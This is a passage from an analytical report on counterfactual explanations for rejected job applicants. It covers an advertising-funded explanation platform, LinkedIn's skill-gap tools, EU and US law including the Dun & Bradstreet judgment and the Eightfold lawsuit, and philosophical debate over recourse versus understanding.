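| Skills in the explanation | Expected income | Study time, beginner | Study time, Dutch speaker |
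|---|---|---|---|
| Python and SQL | 9.7 cents | 280 hours | 280 hours |
| Python and Dutch | 9.7 cents | 800 hours | 220 hours |
| SQL and Dutch | 4.8 cents | 680 hours | 100 hours |
| Python, SQL and Dutch | 9.7 cents | 880 hours | 300 hours |

An employer that chooses by price would show one of the two pairs with Python. If it breaks the tie with Python and SQL, the beginner loses nothing, because that is also her quickest route. The applicant who grew up speaking Dutch would study for 280 hours instead of 100 if she followed the suggestion, and the employer would gain less than five cents. She might well follow it, since most participants in the internship experiment followed the one suggestion they saw.

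The last row of the table shows what Greene and colleagues call a spam explanation, one with unneeded features added to raise its value to advertisers. If the search has found that SQL and Dutch are enough, adding Python doubles the expected advertising income and takes the applicant another 200 hours. "Had you listed Python, SQL and Dutch, you would have been invited" is still true. It would remain true if the employer also added an MBA, which earns no points in this model. With more complicated models, an extra feature can sometimes prevent the favourable decision, but usually it only wastes the applicant's time and money.

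Spam explanations aren't irreducible, so anyone with access to the model can detect them in seconds by leaving out each skill in turn. The applicant doesn't have that access, which is why Greene and colleagues call for independent audits of explanations. An audit that used this test would catch the added MBA, but not an employer that always chose Python and SQL over SQL and Dutch, since both pairs are irreducible. To detect that preference, an auditor would have to compare the explanations people received with the alternatives and their prices.

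### Rejecting more people

Rejected applicants are worth more to advertisers than successful ones, because they are still looking for a way to succeed. This gives a company a reason to reject more people. In the simulation, when the lender raised the score needed for approval from 0.5 to 0.8, it rejected 66% of applicants instead of 12%.

The extra income was only about 25 cents for each additional rejection, and the simulation leaves out what the lender would have earned from those customers. Greene and colleagues suggest that giving up loans for advertising income could be worthwhile when lending is barely profitable. Otherwise, a bank would lose more by turning away a good borrower than it would gain from the advertisements.

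An employer loses less by rejecting a good applicant if others can do the job equally well. But with 200 applicants for one post, it rejects 199 anyway, so it can earn more from advertisements only by attracting more applications. Greene and colleagues warn that someone could post jobs that don't exist, reject everyone and collect the advertising money. At five cents each, 1,000 applicants would bring in about $49, which might be enough for a swindler who can post hundreds of fake jobs at almost no cost. They also imagine a dubious recruitment company that uses a model little better than chance, because selling advertisements pays better than finding suitable people.

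A higher pass mark can also change the advice. If the employer in the analyst example raises the mark from 8 to 9, SQL and Dutch are no longer enough, and both remaining pairs include Python. Every explanation, even one from an honest search, would then include the skill that pays most.

### Whether the money would bring more explanations

Greene and colleagues nevertheless see a case for the platform. They argue that explanations for consumers are rare partly because companies have found no way to make money from them. Advertising paid for search engines and many other free services, and it could also pay for feedback to applicants, most of whom now get little or none. Job seekers would spend less time working out what to improve, and advertisements would save them from having to search for a suitable course. Greene and colleagues think this could particularly help people with few resources.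 To reduce the abuses, they propose that applicants and other affected groups help set the platform's aims, so that it maximises income only within constraints such as fairness and how easily people can act on the advice.

Their own estimate of five cents per rejection weakens this case, because so little money is unlikely to persuade an employer that has so far sent no feedback, especially if it has to build the software first. Charging more would require the practices they warn against. A software vendor that serves hundreds of employers could spread the cost, but it would have the same reason to prefer expensive skills.

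Cost is also only one obstacle. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that companies may withhold explanations to protect trade secrets or to avoid giving applicants grounds for a challenge. The D3 Institute at Harvard, summarising research on how people value explanations, warns that employees may use an AI's predictions but avoid explanations that would expose discrimination. A few cents of advertising income would not outweigh the risk of a lawsuit.

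Competition might produce some explanations even without advertising. *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* models two firms competing for customers and finds that they may offer partial explanations even when no law requires any. Rejected applicants have less power than customers, though, because the employer has already decided not to hire them.

### What job platforms sell beside a skill gap

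LinkedIn already directed users to its own courses on skills they lacked before Greene and colleagues published their proposal. *How Well Do You Match Up with Your Dream Job?* (Sehring, 2018) describes a checklist the site introduced, called "How You Match", which compared a user's education, skills and experience with a vacancy. By March 2022, according to Search Engine Journal, users could look up the most important skills for an occupation and click on one they lacked to see LinkedIn's courses on it.

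In January 2025 LinkedIn launched Job Match, a tool that shows people which qualifications they meet and which they may lack (Telangana Today, *LinkedIn launches AI-powered ‘job match’ feature to simplify job search, recruitment*, 2025). In its announcement, quoted by Social Media Today, LinkedIn promises a summary covering every required and preferred qualification. Subscribers to LinkedIn Premium also get a rating of high, medium or low and help with their résumés and cover letters. The tool also recommends relevant courses, according to Coinlive's *AI-Powered Job Match Tool Assesses Candidate Fit*.

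LinkedIn charges for some of this help. The user guide *LinkedIn* lists tailored course options among the benefits of Premium Career, a paid subscription. According to *Upskill with LinkedIn Learning* (Fore and Suarez, 2024), companies also give employees access to the course library, LinkedIn Learning, to encourage them to learn new skills. The University of Michigan's *From Skill Gaps to Career Growth* describes a training session on using the library's AI Coach and career planning features to turn skill gaps into a step-by-step learning plan.

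The company therefore shows people what they lack and sells products it says will help. None of these accounts mentions outside advertisers bidding for space beside a skill gap, or shows that income from courses affects which gaps a user sees. Unlike the proposed platform, Job Match also can't explain why an employer's model rejected someone, because it compares a profile with the text of a vacancy, usually before the person applies. Like VDAB's skills gap analyses, it lists everything that is missing but doesn't show how much would be enough.

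A complete list leaves less room than a single counterfactual for choosing suggestions by price, because the employer wrote the requirements and the user can compare the list with the job advertisement. LinkedIn could still favour its own courses over a free one elsewhere, or put the most profitable course first. Its business model suggests this possibility, but these sources do not document it.

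Premium is closer to charging applicants for explanations, an idea that Greene and colleagues considered and set aside. They doubted that it would bring in enough money. This model avoids auctioning advertising space beside job seekers' rejections, but job seekers who can't afford Premium learn less about their chances.

Smaller services also identify skill gaps and suggest ways to address them. Jobgether's *How do I improve my job matches?* advises users to add missing skills to their profile and offers a Career Coach and an assessment tool for finding gaps. Jobscan's *Linkedin Optimization Tutorial* collects the skills that appear most often in the job descriptions a user is interested in and tells her to include them in her profile. This helps someone who has a skill but hasn't listed it, which a course seller would have little reason to point out. But someone who lacks the skills could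 use the same advice to game recruiters' searches.

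## What the law entitles a rejected applicant to be told

An employer that rejects an applicant may not be as free as LinkedIn is to choose what to tell people about their missing skills. European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, and a lawsuit in California could give American job applicants a right to see and correct the data behind their scores. Neither right would oblige an employer to advise an applicant on what to change, although the EU's highest court has said that something close to a counterfactual explanation may explain a decision clearly enough.

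### A phone contract for €10 a month

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still contest the decision, give her point of view and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 lets people see the data a company holds about them and, under point (1)(h), obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision.

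Neither article uses the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, which also gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example of an automated decision. Lawyers therefore disagreed for years about whether a right to an explanation existed. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about credit.

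A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, identified as CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month. The credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as a poor risk. When she asked how, the company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also showed her a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

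An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK a better answer, but she received nothing more because the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK sued again, and the court appointed an expert. The expert thought she should get her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges within which different data counted the same. To let her check this information, the company would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

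The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand from it which of her data the company used. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company still has this duty when its system is complicated. The Court reasoned that the right exists so that people can contest decisions, which they can hardly do without knowing why a company turned them down.

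### Whether "Python and SQL" would be enough

One sentence of the judgment describes something very like a counterfactual explanation, without using the term. The Court of Justice of the European Union wrote that, for profiling of this kind, the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. An employer might conclude that it fulfils its duty by telling an applicant, "Had you listed Python and SQL, you would have been invited."

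That reads too much into the judgment. The Court offered this as one possibility among others that a national court *could* accept. In the paragraph before, it required an explanation that lets the person tell which of her data the company used. The sentence about Python and SQL names two of the five skills in the analyst example. It doesn't mention that Dutch would have counted, or that the software gave the applicant credit for Excel and project management. Telling someone "how far" a variation would have changed the result also seems to require more than one example.

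A better answer needn't be much longer. The employer could write: "Our software looked for five skills in your CV: Python, SQL, Dutch, project management and Excel. It found the last two and rejected your application automatically. Any two of the other three would have led to an invitation." This tells the applicant what the software looked for, what it found and what would have changed the result. If she wrote her CV in Dutch and listed PostgreSQL, she will see at once that the software missed her Dutch and her SQL, whichever skills she was thinking of learning.

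In the variant where the model deducts two points for a career break, the letter would have to mention the break because the software used it. An employer that sent only a counterfactual explanation would be most likely to fail to meet the legal requirement in this variant, because such an explanation can omit the break.

The words "actually applied" also matter when an employer uses a language model to screen CVs and write the reasons for rejection. Those reasons may not match what influenced the model's decision, as Mayne and colleagues found when they asked models what would have changed their predictions. CK received an explanation that didn't fit the decision, and the Court required Dun & Bradstreet to explain the difference. An employer that sends out a model's reasons unchecked risks the same problem with every rejection.

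The judgment doesn't specify which variation an employer should describe, and seems to leave that choice to the employer as long as the description is true and the applicant can understand how the software used her data. The employer could describe the variation that requires the least effort from the applicant, or the one that earns the most from advertisers, as in Greene and colleagues' simulation.

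### When a score counts as a decision

An applicant can rely on this right only if the decision was automated. The simplest case is software that rejects every application scoring below a threshold before anyone reads it. But most employers would say that their software scores applications and a recruiter decides.

In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court had already held that a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person, according to Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects*. Employment is a contract too, so the same test should cover a score that a software vendor supplies to an employer. The pymetrics scores that Bommasani and colleagues analysed would probably meet it in Europe, because hiring managers were unlikely to consider anyone who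 scored below 0.5. A score that recruiters see beside the CV and often overrule probably isn't an automated decision.

Many systems lie in between, which is why the Austrian courts disagreed for years about the AMS employability score. Whether a decision counts as automated depends on how recruiters use the score, which an applicant can't observe. Article 15 also lets her ask whether the employer made an automated decision about her. If the employer replies that a recruiter decided, though, she can't show otherwise without knowing how often recruiters depart from the score. A data protection authority can demand that information, but she can't easily get it herself.

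She may also have to find out whom to ask. In CK's case, the company that calculated the score owed her the explanation, even though the phone operator had turned her down. But if a vendor processes applications only on an employer's instructions, the employer will usually be responsible for answering.

### Trade secrets and other applicants

Dun & Bradstreet had refused to disclose more because it regarded its method as a trade secret. Austrian law supported this refusal, since it generally denied people access to their data where access would reveal a business secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected such a blanket rule. A company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person gets to see.

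Employers will probably make the same argument. It would be weak for the analyst post, because the suggested letter reveals that any two of three skills are enough but not how many points each is worth. A vendor with a model trained on millions of careers has more to protect, but it could still describe the kinds of data it used and how changes in an applicant's own data would have affected her score.

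The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data, which happens easily in hiring. If an employer interviews the ten applicants with the highest scores, whether knowing SQL would have got the analyst an interview depends on the tenth applicant's score. In most cases the employer could solve this without a court by telling her that she scored 3 and that the lowest score among those invited was 8.

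The procedure is slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the Luxembourg judgment, which then left the Vienna court to decide exactly what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose. In a hiring case, the employer would have filled the post long before then.

### What the AI Act would add

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, classifies recruitment software as high-risk, including systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses such a system's output to make a decision that significantly affects them, if they consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation has to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

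Article 86 of the AI Act could help applicants whom the GDPR leaves out, because it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. An employer whose recruiters read every CV would still have to explain what part the score played. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation, so it supplements the GDPR. Like the GDPR, it doesn't require anyone to tell the applicant what would have changed the outcome.

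The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU bodies reached a political agreement to delay the Act's implementation, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The European Commission had proposed December 2027 as the latest date for the high-risk rules on systems of this kind. For now, a rejected applicant in Europe is better off relying on the GDPR.

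### Erin Kistler's applications

American lenders have to tell rejected borrowers the main reasons for the rejection, but that duty doesn't extend to employers. Two job applicants are trying to obtain different rights under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law that regulates companies that compile reports on people. In the *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc. Complaint*, filed on 20 January 2026, they argue that the law covers scores from hiring software.

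Erin Kistler has a degree in computer science and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. On 17 December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager posts at PayPal, but didn't get an interview. The application forms' web addresses contained "eightfold.ai/careers". Eightfold's software scores applicants for PayPal, Microsoft and other large employers. The other plaintiff, Sruti Bhaumik, has more than ten years' experience in managing projects. The National Law Review quotes Kistler as saying that she deserves to know what Eightfold collects about her. She also complains that she got no feedback she could act on.

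Eightfold's Match Score runs from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5. According to the complaint, which draws on the company's own engineering blog, the software first uses a language model to compare the vacancy with the applicant's profile. It then calculates more specific features, including how much her skills overlap with those the job requires, how well her past and predicted future job titles fit, how similar her former employers are to this one, how likely she is to accept such a job, and how much she resembles the hiring manager and people who have done the job well. A model trained on tens of millions of past applications combines these features into a score. The complaint alleges that employers typically review only highly ranked candidates.

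A counterfactual search on such a model would find few changes an applicant could make. She can learn a missing skill, but her past employers are fixed, and she has little influence over how much she resembles the hiring manager.

### Is a score a consumer report?

The Act defines a consumer report broadly. It is any communication by a consumer reporting agency that bears on someone's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, and that a recipient uses or expects to use to decide on credit, insurance or employment. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply such reports to others. The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold does this when it gathers data on applicants, evaluates them and sells the results to employers.

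Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, describing itself as a software company whose customers build its product into their own systems for internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In a later brief, it denied compiling dossiers from outside sources or selling reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). It has also said publicly that it uses only what applicants submit and what its customers authorise, and that candidates can view and correct errors (HR Brew, *AI-powered hiring platform Eightfold AI faces lawsuit over hiring data*, 2026).

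The Kistler complaint contradicts this. It cites Eightfold's privacy policy as confirming that the platform takes in professional data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub. It also alleges that Eightfold keeps applicants' data after they apply to one employer and can use it to evaluate them for other jobs. If so, the argument about internal use is much weaker, because PayPal would be receiving an evaluation based partly on information that neither PayPal nor the applicant had supplied for that job.

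The plaintiffs' point about training data is weaker. Eightfold advertises that its model has learnt from more than a billion career histories, but learning from other people's careers isn't the same as holding a file on Kistler. A doctor can use what she learnt from thousands of patients to treat a new one without having any prior information about him.

Earlier authorities support both sides. In 2015 a federal judge in California held that LinkedIn's Reference Searches were not consumer reports, according to Mintz's *California District Court Holds LinkedIn's Reference Searches* (2015). They showed an employer which people in its network had worked at the same company as the applicant at the same time. A Match Score is closer to a consumer report, because it evaluates the applicant herself. In 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published guidance that the Act could cover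 algorithmic scores for employment, including scores that draw on data from a vendor's other customers. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in May 2025, according to FindLaw. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) notes that withdrawing guidance doesn't change the statute.

Eightfold had moved the case to federal court (No. 3:26-cv-1768). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on the motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026 and hadn't ruled when Epstein Becker Green reviewed the case late that summer. A ruling against Eightfold on the motion would let the case continue but wouldn't decide whose account of the data is correct.

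### What Kistler would get if she won

If the Act applies, before an employer obtains a report on an applicant, it must tell her in a separate document that it will do so and get her authorisation. Before rejecting her because of the report, it must give her a copy and a description of her rights. She can ask the agency for the information it holds on her and where it came from. If she disputes any of it, the agency must investigate and correct any errors.

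These rights would help Kistler if something in her file is wrong, but they wouldn't give her the feedback she says she wants. If Eightfold's data left out ten of her 19 years of experience, she could find the gap and have it corrected. The rights would help much less if the data are right and her score is low because she doesn't resemble the people PayPal has hired before. She could dispute a job title, but it is hard to prove that a prediction of 2.5 out of 5 is inaccurate. Eightfold might also withhold the score itself under an exception in the Act's access provision for risk scores and predictors, and she would then depend on the copy from the employer.

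The Act also wouldn't cover every screening model. In the analyst example, the employer runs its own points system on the CVs it receives. No outside company compiles anything, so there is no consumer reporting agency and no report. An American in that position could miss out on the job because the software misread "PostgreSQL", and this law would give her no right to find out.

A vendor can owe statutory damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. With a million applicants and one such violation each, that comes to between $100 million and $1 billion. Avoiding that liability is a far better reason to show people their data than the five cents per rejection that advertising might bring in.

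### State laws

Most of the laws American states have passed on AI in hiring require employers to disclose that they use it. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions, and Texas has banned the use of AI with intent to discriminate. New York City requires notice and bias audits. From October 2027, Connecticut will require a notice that names the software, its purpose and the kinds of data it analyses. None of the state laws that Epstein Becker Green lists as in force requires employers to give rejected applicants reasons. California's "No Robo Bosses" bill, which the legislature passed in August 2026, concerns dismissal and discipline, so it wouldn't help applicants either.

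Colorado came closest with its AI Act of 2024, which would have obliged employers to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision. The state postponed the law from February to June 2026, then repealed it before it took effect, after Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to block it. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027. An employer that rejects someone with the help of software the law covers will have 30 days to send her a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It must also tell her how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. She can ask to see and correct her data and, the National Law Review reports, ask for a review by a trained person with the authority to overrule the software.

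A description of the decision and the software's role doesn't necessarily include a reason. "We rejected your application after our software ranked it in the bottom half" describes both, but the applicant still doesn't know why she was in the bottom half. Whether such a description is enough will depend largely on the rules that Colorado's attorney general must issue by 1 January 2027 to clarify this duty (Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so the applicant can't sue, but an employer that sends an empty description risks a fine of up to $20,000 per violation.

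### Data, reasons or changes

The laws differ in what they give an applicant and in when they give it:

| Right | Data to correct | Reasons to understand | Changes to make | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: access to data | Yes | No | No | On request |
| GDPR: explanation of an automated decision | Shows which data counted | Yes | Possibly, as part of the explanation | On request |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | Main elements of the decision | No | On request, once it applies |
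| Fair Credit Reporting Act, if it covers scores | Yes, with sources | No | No | Before the rejection |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Yes, on request | Possibly | No | Within 30 days after the rejection |

The timing of the disclosure may matter as much as its content. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the applicant would see the report while the post is still open, so a correction could get her the job. With the other rights, she learns what happened only after the rejection, when the employer may already have hired someone else. But an employer with thousands of applicants would have to send each of them a report before turning them down, and some employers might stop buying scores to avoid this.

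Correcting data can also help for longer than following a skill suggestion, because the suggested skill may not satisfy the next employer's model. If a vendor passes a wrong job title to a hundred employers, one correction improves every later application to any of them. This is true only if vendors keep such files, and Eightfold denies that it does.

Reasons can also reveal that a decision was unlawful, and neither corrected data nor suggested changes can replace them for that purpose. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case against another vendor of screening software, a federal judge allowed a disability law claim to proceed in June 2026. Epstein Becker Green reports that the plaintiff alleges the software treats gaps in employment, which often result from medical leave, as a sign of disability. If the analyst's career break was a medical leave, a letter listing the two-point deduction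 would give her a reason to see a lawyer, whereas she would probably look for a course if she were told only that Python and SQL would have been enough.

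## Action or understanding: the dispute over autonomy and responsibility

Philosophers disagree about whether a rejected applicant should first hear advice on what to change or reasons she can challenge. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, defend recourse by arguing that people can plan their lives only if they know how to reverse unfavorable decisions. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, reply that people should first understand why a decision went against them, and that advice on what to change can hide the reason.

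### Plans that depend on other people's decisions

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano start from how people plan. Someone who wants a holiday in Hawaii may need savings, which require a second job, which requires a certificate, which requires a training course. Each step makes sense only if she can trust it to lead to the next. If an employer then turns her down without saying what it wanted, she loses the holiday as well as the job, and has no way to repair the plan.

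Venkatasubramanian and Alfano value recourse for more than the single decision it reverses. Borrowing a term from the philosopher Philip Pettit, they call it a modally robust good, meaning one that would provide its benefit in many possible situations, not only the one that occurs. Friendship is an example, because a friend would still help you if your luck changed. A job seeker who has recourse in this sense can plan with confidence before anyone has rejected her. They also argue, on Kantian grounds, that human dignity rests on the capacity to choose one's own goals and direct one's own life, and that recourse helps protect this capacity.

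Advice to learn SQL seldom meets this demanding standard. The advice has to stay valid while the applicant studies, so they suggest giving it an expiry date and honouring it until then, even if the model changes. An employer could promise an interview on those terms, but it can't keep a post open. Advice from different employers can also conflict. In their example, research universities tell an unsuccessful academic to publish more, while small teaching colleges tell her to stop publishing and teach more, so following either suggestion makes the other harder to follow.

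Their argument also supports the right to contest a decision, because they count appeals against faulty data as a form of recourse. They propose a notice describing the profile that would have succeeded. A person who thinks her record should already match that profile is told to appeal, and anyone else gets a deadline for making the changes. Such a notice would have shown the applicant whose knowledge of PostgreSQL the software missed that she didn't need a course.

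### A perfect selection system that nobody understands

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, reaches a similar conclusion from a hiring example. An imaginary program, GOV-1, uses a questionnaire to select candidates for all government jobs. It chooses better than any team of people or rival program, it is unbiased, the government takes responsibility for the program's mistakes, and applicants can ask for a second assessment without AI. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers.

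A student who hopes to work for the government can't tell whether to take an extra maths course or keep her role in the student union. She also can't weigh the job against other things she wants, such as a family or time to learn the sitar, because she doesn't know what she would have to give up to get it. Vaassen concludes that a system can be accurate, fair and open to appeal and still undermine people's autonomy.

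The student needs this information years before she applies, so feedback after a rejection would come too late. She also needs to know which patterns hold for most applicants. Vaassen imagines that a Twitter handle without numbers might raise one narrow group's chances by 0.02 percent. Knowing that would help nobody plan, but everyone should know if a degree is almost always necessary. The argument therefore supports publishing the main criteria in advance at least as much as it supports individual counterfactual explanations.

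Publishing them has drawbacks. Membership of a debating club, like commits on GitHub, may become a weaker sign of ability once students know that GOV-1 rewards it. If GOV-1 favours expensive private universities, knowing this will mostly help people who can afford to attend them.

### The case of Kyle Behm

People need explanations for more than planning. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh bases the right on "informed self-advocacy", a person's ability to represent her interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution's rules. This includes having a say in the rules, holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness, and adjusting her own behaviour to qualify. An applicant trying to qualify needs to know what generally helps people meet the criteria, but to object she needs to know the criteria themselves and the employer's reasons for using them.

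Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. All the applications included personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Doctors had diagnosed him with bipolar disorder about eighteen months before. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a complaint with the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father, and would not have known that a "red" score might be grounds for a complaint.

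A counterfactual explanation could have told Behm which answers to change. He might then have got a job by misrepresenting himself, and the employers would have kept using the test. An explanation of why the employers thought the test predicted good work would have let him challenge their reasoning.

Vredenburgh leaves open how far the right to an explanation extends in the labour market, and does not argue that every employer owes one to every rejected applicant. She suggests that one employer's decision usually matters less than a refusal of credit. Behm's experience weakens that comparison, because when many employers use similar tests, a low score can shut someone out of a whole line of work. Vredenburgh also wants people to have free access to experts and advocates, who could notice when the same thing happens to many applicants. Where there are few routes to a good job, she thinks it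 may be better to create more routes than to give people better advice about the existing ones.

### Two true explanations for one refusal

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh reject the view that explanations offering recourse are ethically the best kind. In their main example, a bank's model refuses a loan to a 65-year-old. He would have got the loan if he had been five to ten years further from retirement age, or if he had had $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income a year. His age weighed most in the decision, but he can change only his debt and income. If the bank gives him only the counterfactual about debt and income, it offers him recourse but hides the main reason for the refusal.

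The same thing can happen in hiring. Suppose the model in the analyst example also deducts 4 points from anyone over 55, and two applicants, aged 35 and 58, both list Python, Dutch, project management and Excel.

| | Aged 35 | Aged 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Points for skills | 9 | 9 |
| Deduction for age | 0 | 4 |
| Score (pass mark 8) | 9, invited | 5, rejected |
| Score with SQL added | 12, invited | 8, invited |

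The older applicant hears, "Had you listed SQL, you would have been invited." This is true, and she can act on it. But the younger applicant didn't need SQL, so the older one would be studying for 80 hours to make up for her age. Any search restricted to actionable features will leave out her age and return SQL, even if nobody lies or looks for a convenient answer.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh therefore propose an "understanding-first" approach, in which an explanation must identify the main reasons for the model's decision, whether or not the person can change them. For the older applicant, the explanation would be "Had you been under 55, you would have been invited." She can take this to a lawyer even though she can't change her age.

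### Who is responsible for the rejection

They first object that recourse can shift responsibility from the institution to the person it turned down. They compare it to a fire that spreads quickly through an apartment building because the developer broke safety regulations by using flammable materials. When the tenants ask why it spread so fast, the landlord could truthfully reply that it would not have spread if they had installed fountains along the walls instead of keeping furniture and books there. The tenants could even follow this advice in their next home, but it conceals who was at fault.

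The comparison is convincing for the applicant over 55, because the employer chose to use a model that penalises her age. It is less convincing when the employer's requirement is reasonable. If a haulage firm rejects a driver who has no lorry licence, the missing licence is both the main reason for the rejection and what she would need to change, so telling her about it hides nothing. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that the two kinds of explanation sometimes coincide, but they object to assuming that the model is fair before anyone has checked.

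Vaassen argues that people are less responsible for missing a goal if they had no way of knowing how to reach it. It seems to follow that good advice makes an applicant more responsible for what happens next. That is reasonable if the job requires SQL and she has the time to learn it. But the advice doesn't make her responsible for the original rejection, and an explanation that begins "Had you listed SQL" can easily give her the impression that it does.

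Venkatasubramanian and Alfano recognise the danger of self-blame. They describe a would-be pilot with poor eyesight who could qualify only by having risky surgery. Recommending the surgery suggests that she has only herself to blame if she declines. They propose a limit on how burdensome a recommendation can be. Above that limit, the institution would tell her that recourse is probably not feasible and mention the surgery only for information. Counting how often people reach the limit could show where society has to change instead of the individual. This safeguard would not help the older applicant, though, because 80 hours of study is a modest burden, and advice that is easy to follow can still hide an unfair reason.

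Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also answer the objection that recourse distracts from insecure work and other underlying problems by giving individuals one more task. They reply that academics can work on both recourse and those problems, and that privileged people already have recourse. For example, rich people hire lawyers to cancel parking tickets, and well-connected people call in favours to get jobs. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano want to distribute this advantage more evenly. That is a good reason to give everyone advice, but the older applicant would still face a deduction that the younger one doesn't.

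Even a fair and accurate model may need an explanation that goes beyond the individual. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that when social injustice shapes the data, any explanation about one person can point to the wrong cause. The Austrian employability score had a related problem because it counted a regional shortage of jobs as part of a person's own prospects.

### Four assumptions behind a suggestion

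The second charge is that recourse depends on assumptions that usually go unstated. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh name four:

- **No outside obstacles.** "If you had a career in engineering instead of teaching" ignores discrimination, crowded job markets and barriers to education.
- **Similar costs for everyone.** Another degree is feasible for someone with time and money, but not for someone who has little of either.
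- **Immediate action.** Advice to have $50,000 less debt treats years of repayments as a single step.
- **Shared values.** Advice to cut "non-essential" spending may count church donations or family gatherings as waste.

All four can affect job seekers. A suggestion that a job seeker retrain as a programmer may not account for employers' reluctance to hire beginners over 50, the cost of childcare during the course, or the months without a wage. It also assumes that a programming job is worth giving up her present occupation for.

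Better software could deal with part of this. But it would still suggest changes to the applicant, because its data describe her and not the employer's habits or the price of childcare.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh concede that their approach doesn't escape the problem of values. They consider the explanation "If you had not been Black, your application would have been shortlisted." To judge whether it is true, someone has to define race and decide what else about the applicant would have been different, perhaps her name, school or previous jobs. They think the problem is less serious for an explanation that aims at understanding, partly because it doesn't tell anyone how to live. That seems right, although an employer can still choose the definitions that suit it.

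### Explanation hacking

A complex model can have thousands of counterfactuals for a single decision, so someone has to select from them. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare the danger of this selection to p-hacking, in which researchers switch variables or stop collecting data at a convenient moment to get a statistically significant result. A company could similarly look for a counterfactual that conceals bias, or give applicants one about SQL and a regulator one about experience. The advertising proposal showed that money could influence the choice too. Unlike many p-hacked findings, the selected counterfactuals can all be true, so an auditor would have to look at what the company left out.

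Sullivan and Kasirzadeh recommend "pre-registration" as a safeguard. Whoever designs the explanations would record the assumptions, values and method in advance and keep to them, even when someone dislikes the result. This would stop an employer from changing its method after an awkward answer. It would not by itself help the applicant over 55, because the employer could register a rule such as "show the smallest change in skills" and follow it. But an auditor could see from the record that the rule always leaves out age.

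Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also want to move away from tools that let people flip through explanations until they find one they like. They accept that interactive searches, which help job seekers refuse a suggestion and ask for another, may be useful for finding advice, as long as nobody confuses the result with the reason for the decision. For example, an applicant can rule out Python because she is choosing her own plan, but if an employer rules out age, it changes its account of what it did.

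### Finding the main reason

The understanding-first approach works only if someone can identify the main reasons. This is easy for the applicant over 55, who lost 4 points for her age and 3 for lacking SQL. The main reasons are less clear for the original analyst, because she didn't need any particular one of the three skills she lacked to get an interview.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) suggests that this difficulty is common. It divides counterfactual explanations into necessary reasons, which are concise and informative but may not exist for a given decision, and sufficient reasons, which always exist but can be very numerous. Both are generally impractical to compute, except in restricted settings such as data with only yes-or-no features. An employer that promised to give "the main reason" for each rejection might therefore have to choose among several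 reasons.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh reply that several reasons can be true while one matters more than the others, and that researchers should work on judging their importance. They don't offer a finished method, but one of their suggestions is to combine counterfactuals from many people and look for features that matter consistently. But in the example, if only one applicant in twenty is over 55, the age deduction plays no part in the other nineteen decisions and could look unimportant, even though it decided hers.

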